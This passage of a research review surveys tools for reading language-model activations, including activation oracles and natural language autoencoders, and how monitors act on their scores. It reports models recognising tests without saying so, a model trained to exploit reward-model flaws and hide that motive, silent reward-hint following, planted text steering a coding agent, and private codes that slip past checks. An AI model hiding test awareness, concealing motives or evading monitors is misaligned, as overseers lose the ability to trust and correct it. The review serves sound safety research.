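| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The stated number is not a useful measure of confidence. Gemma 2 9B's oracle gave 100 nearly every time, and Qwen3.6 27B's gave higher numbers, on average, when it was wrong. Agreement works much better, and it can be reasonably well calibrated once researchers have used about five secrets they already know to adjust the amount of randomness.

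Forced choice works best because it excludes words that aren't candidates but may be more probable than the answer. If an oracle gives "secret" a probability of 40%, "moon" 12%, and the other 19 candidates 8% in total, its free answer will probably be "secret". When it must choose among the 20 candidates, "moon" gets 12 of their combined 20 percentage points, or 60%. Nearly all the wrong free answers in the experiment named none of the candidates.

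With forced choice, where an oracle picks from a list of possible answers, at least 90% of the more confident half of each oracle's answers were right. But an auditor looking for an unknown goal doesn't have such a list. The most trustworthy way to use an oracle therefore has much the same limitation as a probe.

### Descriptions without a question

A question can also suggest the oracle's answer. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, the question offered a choice between "evaluation" and "deployment", so the oracle could have picked the more plausible one without finding either in the activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic that doesn't use a question.

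A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the monitored model. One copy, the verbaliser, receives one token's activations from one layer and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The other, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activations. Pasquali and colleagues' autoassociator also had to reproduce its input, but it passed the information through hidden units instead of English.

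If h is the original list of activations, V the verbaliser and R the reconstructor, training minimises the average of

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Training doesn't require anyone to label what the activations contain. At each step, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activations, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce the activations from each one. Training then makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions like those that led to accurate reconstructions, and teaches the reconstructor to reproduce the activations more closely from the same descriptions.

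This formula does not require readable English, and without preparation the verbaliser produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had prompted to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

They score the result by comparing its error with that of always guessing the average activations:

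share explained = 1 − (error of the NLA) / (error of guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.6, for example, an error of 0.15 is 75% lower, so the share is 0.75. The share was 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

NLAs take a lot of compute to train and run. The main phase of training for Gemma 3 27B used 16 H100 chips for a day and a half, or about 576 GPU-hours. The verbaliser also generates about 500 tokens for each token it describes, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

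### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Opus 4.6 before release. In one transcript where the model switched to Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka and well before the model wrote any Russian. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired English translations of foreign-language prompts with answers still in the original language.

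NLAs also produced signs that the model recognised tests without saying so in its text. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will make it look safer than it is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured such recognition on 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6. They had the verbaliser describe 50 randomly chosen tokens from each response, and flagged the response if another language model judged that any of the descriptions referred to a test.

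This method flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, none of the model's responses openly mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of 16% on a test of destructive actions during programming and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. The rate was below 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

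These percentages do not measure how strongly the model expected a test. Checking 100 tokens instead of 50 would flag more responses. Checking 50 can also miss responses that openly mention a test. In an evaluation that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, more responses openly mentioned a test than the method flagged. This was the only evaluation where more than 5% of responses openly mentioned one.

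The verbaliser could also add the idea of a test. One description counted as recognition was "Consistent with swebench task format". The activations might have encoded only the kind of code involved, and the verbaliser might have supplied the name because it had seen such problems before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a verbaliser can infer things the activations don't encode, although they think this is harder from one token's activations than from a whole transcript.

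Two experiments tested the measure by changing how test-like the situation was. Adding a direction that represents "this is a test" to the model's activations raised the rate in all six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations, though some of the differences were within noise. The experiment with added directions is good evidence that a verbaliser can detect the idea of a test when it is present, but weaker evidence about how often the idea is present when nobody adds it.

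Anthropic also tested NLAs on a model with a known hidden motive. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the reward models that score its answers, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this motive. An AI agent had to find the motive without access to the training data. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other tools for reading activations. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the motive behind them.

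### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that an NLA's description can identify activations without being true of them. Similarly, "the woman with the cello" may lead a porter to the right passenger even if the case holds a double bass. Successful reconstruction shows that the text carried enough information to find the activations again, not that it described them correctly.

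In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took an NLA that Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5 7B and changed one specific claim at a time in its descriptions to a false alternative. Reconstructions from the NLA's descriptions scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but changing a claim made a clear difference to the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher because the test is insensitive. A control detected a topic that the activations did contain in only 28% of cases. Reconstruction still worked when the descriptions were paraphrased but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend more on the general subject than on particular facts.

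Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the descriptions from four released NLAs against the original texts. Between 76% and 93% of the claims either had no support in the text or contradicted it. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave Kristopher Ellis and two other names. The descriptions were still informative, because a language model that received only the descriptions could pick the text's real continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. Some unsupported claims might also accurately describe what the model being described expected to come next, since the check covered only the text so far.

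Better reconstruction doesn't seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed about the same during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved.

The formula can also fail to reward a true statement. In an example from Lek and colleagues, the activations are equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of them. If the reconstructor then guesses "right", its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. Without the description, the same guess gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so writing "horizontal" does not increase the verbaliser's reward. Lek and colleagues propose a different reward, based on removing noise from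 the activations with the description's help, that credits such information. This reward slowed the growth of unsupported claims but did not eliminate them.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used an NLA's own reconstructor to score descriptions. The right description scored better than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It scored better than a copy of itself with one claim made false in only 60% of 35 comparisons, which is compatible with chance (50%). Denamganaï also had to assume that the NLA's original description was true, which the other findings make doubtful.

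### Telling what was read from what was invented

Researchers can easily check a claim about the text against the text itself, but they need indirect evidence for a claim about the model's plans or suspicions because there is no record of these to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general subject were right more often than names and quotations, and that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They recommend looking for repeated themes. Repetition doesn't prove that a claim is true, because a verbaliser could make the same wrong inference from several similar sets of activations.

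A stronger test is to change the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme for "grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme as intended, usually ending the line with "mouse" or "house".

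That edit might have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely. In another experiment, the system prompt indicated a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers more common. Because the edit did not add a request for an odd number, this is better evidence that the description had captured something the model was using.

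Researchers can check an NLA's descriptions using other methods. In one transcript, a faulty calculator tool gave 492 for a sum, but Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. Attribution graphs, which trace how internal features contribute to an output, showed the same thing.

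The verbaliser and reconstructor may also develop a private code, in which a false phrase reliably stands for something else. Dingeto found such codes in all five ordinary training runs on small artificial tasks. A second reconstructor, trained separately, exposed the codes because it could use the true claims but made little use of the coded ones. The released NLAs do not appear to rely on codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated descriptions into French with little loss in reconstruction, and Denamganaï's rewording test gave a similar result.

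A probe can check some of a verbaliser's claims. Dingeto trained a small language model, Pythia 160M, so that certain information stayed easy for a linear probe to read. The probe separated the verbaliser's true claims from its false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without this training. When an adversary rewrote the descriptions to include false claims that still allowed the activations to be reconstructed well, the AUROC was 0.95 with the training and 0.51 without it. The method only works for information that developers can choose in advance, and it requires changing the monitored model.

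Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to train NLAs to invent less. Near the end of training, they used a language model to reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones. This made more of the checkable claims accurate and did little harm otherwise, except that the NLA detected artificially added concepts less often. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which is an easy way to avoid false claims.

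They also built tests with known answers. In one, Qwen3 8B solved mathematics problems without writing out its working, and a judge checked whether the NLA's description named a plausible method. Another test involved identifying the period in which a book was written. Scores on both rose early in training and then fell, although reconstruction kept improving. Using the reconstruction score to decide when to stop training would therefore have produced a worse tool for these tasks.

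## What reading the activations adds to reading the text

A monitor that reads activations can be accurate even if everything it detects is also in the transcript. If a user asks for malware, both the activations and the request will show that the topic is malware. Researchers use the term "privileged access" for cases where the activations carry information about a network's behaviour that its visible text does not.

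A language model's weights and the exact text it has processed together determine its activations, so anyone who has both can run the text through the model again and reproduce them, apart from small rounding differences. The practical question is how much worse a monitor does with only the text, another model's activations, or the same model's activations from a slightly different run. Researchers have tried all three, and the results differ.

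### Only the text

The simplest control gives a language model the text and the monitor's question but withholds the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) applied this control to two early methods for describing activations in words, Patchscopes and a model trained on the LatentQA data. Earlier researchers had tested these methods on simple facts, such as the currency of a country named in the text. With activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the trained model was right 64% of the time and Patchscopes 38%. Llama was also right 64% of the time from the text alone. With Mistral's Ministral 8B, the trained model scored 61% and Patchscopes 27%, while Ministral scored 68% from the text alone.

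A describing model that passes such a test may be using its own knowledge of the country rather than information in the activations. To separate the two, Millicent Li and colleagues trained the monitored model on biographies of invented people with invented tastes. It learned the facts, but both methods scored 0 on all six kinds of question about them. When the researchers instead taught the facts only to the describing model, it answered 12% to 50% of the questions correctly, depending on the method and subject. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since there were few possible answers.

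The activations may have contained the facts despite the zero scores. A describing model that has never encountered the name of an invented dish may be unable to write it, even if the activations encode it.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, compared newer tools, including activation oracles and natural language autoencoders (NLAs), with reading the text alone. They looked for unexpected behaviour in real conversations and edited the prompts to find its cause. In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B had to explain some code containing a function called randomNum(max, min), and wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after an investigating agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", which showed that the original names had caused the mistake.

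Claude Opus 4.8 then read each transcript and estimated the probability that a proposed edit would substantially change the behaviour. In some runs it could also question an activation oracle, read an NLA's descriptions, or use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into labelled features. None of the tools helped. Across 1,294 proposed edits and a range of settings, they changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with the tools than Opus.

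The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The NLA output stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Earlier successes, such as naming a hidden word, did not require identifying a causal link. A hidden word stands out because it is in the activations but not in the text, whereas anyone reading the code can see the names "max" and "min". The tools may have missed a link that is present in the activations, because nobody had trained them to look for it.

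Karvonen and colleagues also question whether NLAs suggest causes that nobody would have guessed. They described the case in which Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian to two older models and asked for five possible causes. The correct one, faulty training data, was among the first three guesses in all ten attempts by Opus 4.1 and in six of ten by Opus 4.5. In three other published NLA case studies, the right cause was among the first three guesses at least eight times in ten. Both models' training data predates the NLA paper, so they could not have memorised the answers. Developers would still have to find out which guess was right, and activations might help with that.

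### Another model's activations

Activations are more likely to add information beyond the text when a probe is trained on the task itself. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using activations from the end of the question. Some probes used activations from the model that would answer. Others were trained to predict that same model's correctness from a different model's activations for the same question, so they had no access to the first model's internal activity.

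On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no reliable advantage. The three main models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, succeed or fail together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A probe that predicts whether Llama will succeed can therefore usually predict whether Qwen will too. This overlap may also be why Gnosis worked on sibling models.

Ashuach and colleagues then scored the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now gave better predictions in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage appeared between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the layers and grew with depth. This may be because later layers retrieve facts that one model has memorised and another hasn't. In mathematics there was no advantage at any depth, perhaps because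 the difficulty lies in the problem rather than in what a particular model remembers.

The factual advantage closed only about 5% of the gap between the best rival probe and a perfect score. In a version of the test that added a larger model, Gemma's own probe led the best rival by 0.034 AUROC on trivia questions, or 6.8% of that gap. These figures imply AUROCs of about 0.50 for the rival and 0.53 for Gemma's probe, so neither was much better than guessing. The test may also handicap the rival. If a probe on Llama has partly learned to detect Llama's own success, that will push its predictions the wrong way on questions that Llama gets right and Gemma gets wrong.

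Differences between models can be much larger when the reader is a whole language model. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions. They trained a copy of Qwen3 8B and a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to predict how Qwen's answer would change without the hint. The copy of Qwen was exactly right 83% of the time and the copy of Llama 58%. Without training, Qwen was exactly right 9% of the time.

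The copy of Qwen has an advantage because it can process the question as Qwen would and reach the answer Qwen prefers. This is a kind of privileged access, but it comes from having Qwen's weights and doesn't require the activations from the original run.

A different model can also read the activations. In another task, Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to describe what kind of text activates a given feature of Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100, and its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, scored 77. Qwen3 8B scored 70, and Llama 3.1 70B, almost nine times as large, scored at most 74. Models whose activations resembled those of the monitored model gave better descriptions. This fits the argument in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a different model must first learn to translate the monitored model's activations. Llama 3.1 8B also needed fewer examples than Qwen3 8B to learn the task.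 With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, while Qwen3 8B reached 24% to 66%.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the same two models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict how prompt edits would change their own and each other's behaviour in real conversations. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did when trained on the same examples. The hint task may be unusual in this respect. Removing a hint changes nothing if the hint agrees with the answer the model already preferred, so a reader that can work out that answer has solved much of the task. An edit such as renaming a function's parameters probably offers no comparable shortcut.

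Other results also conflict. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations of their own behaviour helped other models predict that behaviour more than explanations by models from other families, even stronger ones. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, cites a finding by Song and colleagues that models predicted their own sampling temperature no better than they predicted that of other models. Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is.

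### The same model in a different run

Oldfield and colleagues controlled for differences between models by having all the monitors in each comparison read the same model. Only one of those monitors read the run that had produced the behaviour.

In the main task, a forum poster asks whether they were in the wrong, and a hint suggests an answer. The model replies with one of two tokens, and the monitor judges whether the hint changed the reply. Suppose the hint says that the poster was in the wrong, and the model agrees. The case is positive if the model sided with the poster when there was no hint, and negative if it blamed the poster without the hint too. The researchers left out cases where the model rejected the hint, so the reply always matches the hint and can't by itself reveal the label.

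The monitor was the LoRA adapter that switches on only after the exchange ends and reads the stored computation. As a check, the researchers added a random vector to the model's activations in some runs and subtracted it in others. The text contained no sign of the change, but monitors learned to tell whether the vector had been added or subtracted, so they can read information that exists only in the activations.

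For the main experiment, Oldfield and colleagues altered the exchange in three ways:

- **Paraphrase:** a small language model rewrote the post in different words.
- **Changed formatting:** the words stayed the same, but the whole exchange appeared in a single user message, with tags to show who had written what.
- **Added system prompt:** the words and format stayed the same, but an extra instruction told the model that it would see a replay of a completed conversation.

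They trained a separate monitor on each kind of altered run, using the labels from the original run. The table gives the average AUROC over five rounds of training.

| Method | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Probability margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Monitor, paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
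| Monitor, changed formatting | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The probability margin needs no trained monitor, only the probabilities that the model gave to its two possible answers in the original run:

margin = ln p(other answer) − ln p(hinted answer)

The margin is −0.41 if the model gives the hinted answer a probability of 60% and the other answer 40%, and −4.60 if it gives them 99% and 1%. The first case gets the higher score because a model that only just chose the hinted answer is more likely to have chosen differently without the hint.

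The monitor on the original run beat the best control by between 0.004 and 0.014, and for Gemma 4 12B the difference could be due to chance. These gains are small, but near the top of the scale a small gain removes a larger share of the remaining errors. For Qwen3 32B, the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from about 4.4% with the best control to about 3% with the monitor on the original run.

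In the second task, where planted text told a coding agent to accept a code change, the gain over the best control was about 0.01 for both models tested. The probability margin was much less dependable here. It scored 0.56 for Qwen3 14B, compared with 0.94 for the monitor on the original run. For Gemma 4 12B, it scored 0.82 and the monitor scored 0.80, although this difference could also be due to chance. Oldfield and colleagues suspect this monitor had too little training data, since it had less than half as many examples as the others.

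The original run was more useful where the model's behaviour depended on the wording. For 13% to 17% of the forum cases, paraphrasing the post changed the model's answer without the hint, so the two versions had different labels. Every method did worse on these cases, and the AUROC of the probability margin was up to 0.275 lower than on the rest. The monitor on the original run had the highest average for all four models, often by a wider gap than on the other cases. The model may have been close to undecided in these cases, so small differences between runs mattered. But each test set had fewer than 200 of them, and the researchers don't claim to know why the original activations help.

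Original activations also helped Qwen3 14B's monitor when it read a run without a hint and had to predict whether adding a hint would change the answer. So the advantage can't come only from signs that the model has just followed a hint.

None of these controls is a text-only monitor, so they don't show how well a reader of the text alone would do. Even the monitor trained on paraphrases reads the activations of the model whose behaviour it predicts. Asking the model directly gave a low score, but the model had no training on the task, and it had the activations as well as the original text. The experiment does show that a monitor can do almost as well with activations from a rerun as with those from the original run.

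An auditor who arrives after the event can recreate the activations from the model's weights and a record of the exact tokens, even if nobody saved the activations. Oldfield and colleagues recreated the activations this way for the monitor on the original run, and it worked almost exactly as well as reading them live. An auditor who has only the transcript can't do this and may lose much more by substituting a different model, judging by the hint experiment with Qwen and Llama.

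### What would settle the question

Reading activations can be worthwhile even if a capable reader could get the same information from the text, because probes take so little compute to run. To use a probe for low-compute screening, a developer needs to know only that it works.

Privileged access matters more when the text might be misleading, but the experiments provide little evidence about that case. The models that Oldfield and colleagues tested had at most 32 billion parameters, gave single-token answers, wrote no reasoning and had not been trained to conceal anything. Written reasoning could make activations less useful by putting the evidence in the text, or more useful if it hides the real cause of the answer.

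Karvonen and colleagues face a similar limit, because they could test only behaviour whose cause can be found by editing the prompt. Developers most need activations for questions that these edits can't settle, such as whether a model behaved differently because it silently recognised that it was being tested. The paper argues that failure on the easier questions is a bad sign for the harder ones.

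A better comparison would train four monitors on the same labelled examples. One would be a strong language model that reads only the text. The other three would read activations, one from a different model, one from a rerun of the monitored model, and one from the monitored model's original run. None of these studies compared all four. Researchers would also need to report how many cases each monitor catches at a low false-alarm rate.

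The most decisive tests would use questions whose answers can't be in the text. Two runs of one model on the same text have the same activations, so these tests require two models. Millicent Li and colleagues suggest choosing inputs that the monitored model and the describing model answer differently, then checking whether the describing model changes its answer when it receives the monitored model's activations.

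To test whether activations help a safety monitor, researchers could train two versions of a model that write identical replies to one set of prompts but behave differently on another. The monitor would read only those replies and the activations behind them, and predict which version would misbehave on the other prompts. Any monitor that read only the text would have an AUROC of 0.5, so a reliably higher score would show that the activations contain information the text lacks. Researchers would have to train the monitor on other pairs of models, because otherwise it might only learn to tell these two versions apart. They would also have to create the difference between the versions through broad training, because narrow training to implant a behaviour can leave conspicuous traces in the activations that naturally occurring behaviour does not.

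## Using the monitor's output to change the decision

The simplest way to act on a monitor's score does not change the monitored network. For example, software can withhold an answer that a probe scores as unreliable. A system can also feed the score back into the network to change how it processes the same input or the next one. The designer then has to decide what signal to send back, which part of the network receives it, and when. In 2001, psychologists worked out one set of answers to these three questions in models of human attention.

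### Conflict between responses

In the flanker task, a person sees five letters, such as SSHSS, and presses one of two buttons to identify the middle one. People make more errors and respond more slowly when the outer letters call for the other button. On the trial after such a conflict, the outer letters distract them less. Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict monitoring and cognitive control*, proposed that one brain region detects conflict between responses, which leads other regions to strengthen attention to the task. They tested the idea by adding a single monitoring unit to existing neural-network models of such tasks.

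The unit measures how strongly incompatible responses are active at the same time, using a formula that John Hopfield devised for the "energy" of a network:

E = −Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j w_ij

Here a_i and a_j are the activations of two response units, and w_ij is the weight of the connection between them, which is negative because the responses inhibit each other. *Item-Specific Adaptation and the Conflict-Monitoring Hypothesis* (Blais, Robidoux and colleagues, 2007) sets every weight to −1 and counts each pair once. With two responses, the formula reduces to E = a₁ × a₂. Activations of 0.9 and 0.1 give a conflict of 0.09, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The total activation is 1 in both cases, but the conflict is almost three times as high when the responses are evenly matched.

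After each trial, the conflict helps to set the strength of control on the next one:

C(t + 1) = λ C(t) + (1 − λ)(α E(t) + β)

C(t) is the control on trial t, α and β are fixed scaling numbers, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much earlier trials count. In the flanker model, C is the input to a unit that directs attention to the middle letter. The total input to attention is always 3, so the positions on either side share the remaining 3 − C.

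For this model, Botvinick and colleagues used λ = 0.5, α = 4.41 and β = 1.08. If C starts at 1.5, each side gets 0.75. When the conflict over the whole trial is 0.09, C falls only slightly, to 1.49. When it is 0.25, C rises to 1.84 and each side's share falls to 0.58. With this loop, the model reproduced the human pattern. After a trial with conflicting letters, it was faster and more accurate on conflicting letters and slower on matching ones.

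The same rule worked in two other models, where the signal acted on different units. In a colour-naming task, the signal strengthened the unit that represents the task. In a simple choice task, it weakened a unit that holds both responses close to their threshold, which made the network slower and more accurate after an error.

The monitoring unit receives no information about whether a response was right. It reacts to errors because the network keeps processing the stimulus after responding, so the right response often becomes active while the wrong one still is. If the network never activates the right response, the conflict stays low. This kind of loop would therefore miss a confident mistake, just as a check based on a classifier's highest probability does.

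Blais and colleagues showed that where a monitor's signal is sent matters as much as the signal itself. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a colour word, and they take longer when the word and the ink disagree. Larry Jacoby and colleagues made some items match on most trials and others mismatch on most, with equal numbers of matches and mismatches overall. On mismatched trials, the items that usually matched caused more interference than those that usually mismatched.

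In a version of the 2001 model, control strengthened the whole pathway for colours, so it could not treat one item differently from another. A mismatch added 164.2 processing cycles for the usually matching items and 163.5 for the others. When the same signal strengthened only the connection for the colour on that trial, the delays were 191.5 and 161.3 cycles, a pattern that resembles the human result.

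### Choosing between a fast and a slow solver

A monitor can also hand the task to a different system. In 2021, Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues proposed pairing a fast solver with a slow one, under a supervising module that works in two phases so that easy cases use few computing resources. The first phase quickly checks the time and memory available and the fast solver's confidence. The second runs only if the first finds a reason for doubt, and estimates whether using the slow solver would bring enough extra reward to justify the resources it needs.

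The same group tested a version of this design on navigation. In the experiment by Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation*, a system crosses a grid of 9 by 9 cells. Each move costs 4 points, each broken constraint costs 50, and reaching the goal earns 10. One move in ten goes astray at random. The fast solver chooses the move with the best record in the current cell, while the slow solver simulates how people weigh several options over time. The supervising module then follows these steps for each move:

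1. It looks for any of three warning signs: the system has moved from this cell 200 times or fewer, the fast solver's confidence is 0.4 or less, or the reward on this path is at most 80% of what is usual at this point. If it finds none, it accepts the fast solver's move.
2. If it finds one, but the slow solver has chosen a move in this cell no more than once, it picks a solver at random.
3. Otherwise, it divides the slow solver's average time by the time remaining. If the result is above 1, it accepts the fast solver's move.
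4. If there is enough time, it divides the slow solver's expected gain in reward by the result of step 3, and calls the slow solver if this ratio exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the fast solver's move has an expected reward of −20 and the slow solver's has −8, and the slow solver needs 2 of the remaining 10 seconds. The gain is 12 and the cost is 2/10, or 0.2, so the ratio is 60. In the reported experiment the threshold was 0, so any gain was enough if there was time. The 2021 design was stricter, because the extra reward had to be greater than the cost.

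Two of the warning signs have weaknesses. The confidence formula gives high confidence to a move that the system has usually chosen and that has always earned the same reward, even if that reward was bad. The reward test seems to work backwards on this grid, where the points for an unfinished path are always negative. A path at −100 where −50 is usual has a ratio of 2 and passes, while a better path at −30 has a ratio of 0.6 and fails. The paper does not explain how the system deals with this.

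Over 1,000 paths on each of 10 random grids, the combined system still earned more reward on average than either solver alone and took less time. It relied mostly on the slow solver at first and used the fast one more often after about 450 paths. The fast solver did badly alone because it could learn only from its own poor moves. In the combined system, it also learned from the slow solver's moves.

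Much of the gain may therefore have come from giving the fast solver better experience rather than from recognising doubtful moves. A useful comparison would be a system without monitoring that used the slow solver for the first 450 paths and the fast one afterward.

### A theory of selection among many models

Kawato and Cortese (2021), in *From internal models toward metacognitive AI*, extend selection from two solvers to many modules. In their theory of the brain, which they hope could also guide the design of AI, each module contains two internal models that work in opposite directions. In vision, for example, one infers objects from an image, and the other predicts the image from the objects. When a module suits the situation and has learned well, its two models agree.

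A "cognitive reality monitoring network" at the front of the brain receives an error from each module:

e² = (mismatch between the two models)² + w × (reward prediction error)²

The reward prediction error is the gap between the reward the module predicted and the reward that came, and w sets how much it counts. The monitoring network converts these errors into shares of responsibility:

responsibility of module i = exp(−e_i² / σ²) / Σ_j exp(−e_j² / σ²)

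If three modules have values of e²/σ² of 0.2, 1 and 3, their shares are 66%, 30% and 4%. A module with a larger share has more influence on perception and action, and learns more from the result. For the more abstract modules, the network multiplies this share by an estimate that it can make without using the errors. It could use this estimate to rule out modules for moving the feet during a task that involves only the eyes.

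This arrangement doesn't need to be given the correct answers, because each module compares its own two calculations. But two models can agree and both be wrong, and the reward term would expose only the mistakes that affect reward. Kawato and Cortese cite an experiment in which people who were better at judging their own decisions also learned a difficult task better. They describe this result as compatible with the theory, but it would also be compatible with many other theories.

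### Withholding, reviewing and stopping

Developers of language models usually act on a monitor's score in simpler ways. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes a probe that scores every token while the model writes. If any score passes a threshold, the software stops the answer and outputs "I don't know". Lowering the threshold made the attempted answers more accurate in all the models tested, including Llama 3.3 70B, but left more questions unanswered.

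*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) measures such a trade-off for a model that runs the same layers several times. The system answered only the 70% of questions where its confidence was highest. When the confidence scores came from a probe that used hidden states, 92.6% of the system's answers were right, compared with 88.4% when they came from surface features alone. Out of every 100 questions, the system would leave 30 unanswered and get about 5 wrong with the probe, instead of 8. When it answered 95% of the questions, the difference between the two methods was within noise.

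A system can also find doubtful answers by answering the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree, though this takes more computation. In the same paper, a probe that read the model's activations before it answered added no measurable improvement to a baseline that included agreement among four sampled answers. A probe may still be the better choice where generating four answers per question would take too much computation.

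A system can send a doubtful answer to a person instead of withholding it. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested this on answers that Qwen3 8B gave confidently to questions about financial documents. A reviewer with time to check only some of the answers would start with those ranked most likely to be wrong. Ranking the answers with a probe caught more errors than ranking them by the model's own estimate of whether each answer was true, however many the reviewer could check.

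A monitor that works on unfinished answers could also stop a failing line of reasoning. Gnosis, for example, might score a solution after its first third. In the ten-case example in the first section, a monitor with a threshold of 60% flagged three of the four wrong answers and one of the six right ones. Suppose that it worked equally well a third of the way through, and that each attempt takes 12,000 tokens. Stopping the four flagged attempts at 4,000 tokens would save 32,000 of the 120,000 tokens but lose one right answer. Starting all four again would use another 48,000 tokens, more than stopping them saved, so restarting is worthwhile only if the new attempts succeed often enough.

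The software can redo part of an attempt instead of discarding all of it. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 method by Gan and colleagues that tracks a model's internal states and, when they indicate a problem, goes back and regenerates the affected tokens while adjusting the activations. The two-threshold cascades for detecting misuse are also selective, using extra computation only on uncertain requests.

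### Steering when a reading crosses a threshold

Adjusting the activations, or steering, usually means adding a fixed list of numbers to them as the model runs. Researchers find this list, called a steering vector, by comparing activations from examples that show a behaviour with activations from examples that don't. A vector for refusal makes a model refuse more requests, but harmless ones too. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, therefore added a switch:

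h′ = h + f × α × v

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the steering vector and α is its strength. The switch f is 1 if h is similar enough to a second vector, c, which represents a kind of prompt, and 0 otherwise. To measure this similarity, the method projects h onto c, keeping only the part of h that lies along c, and takes the cosine between h and that part. The cosine is 1 if they have the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

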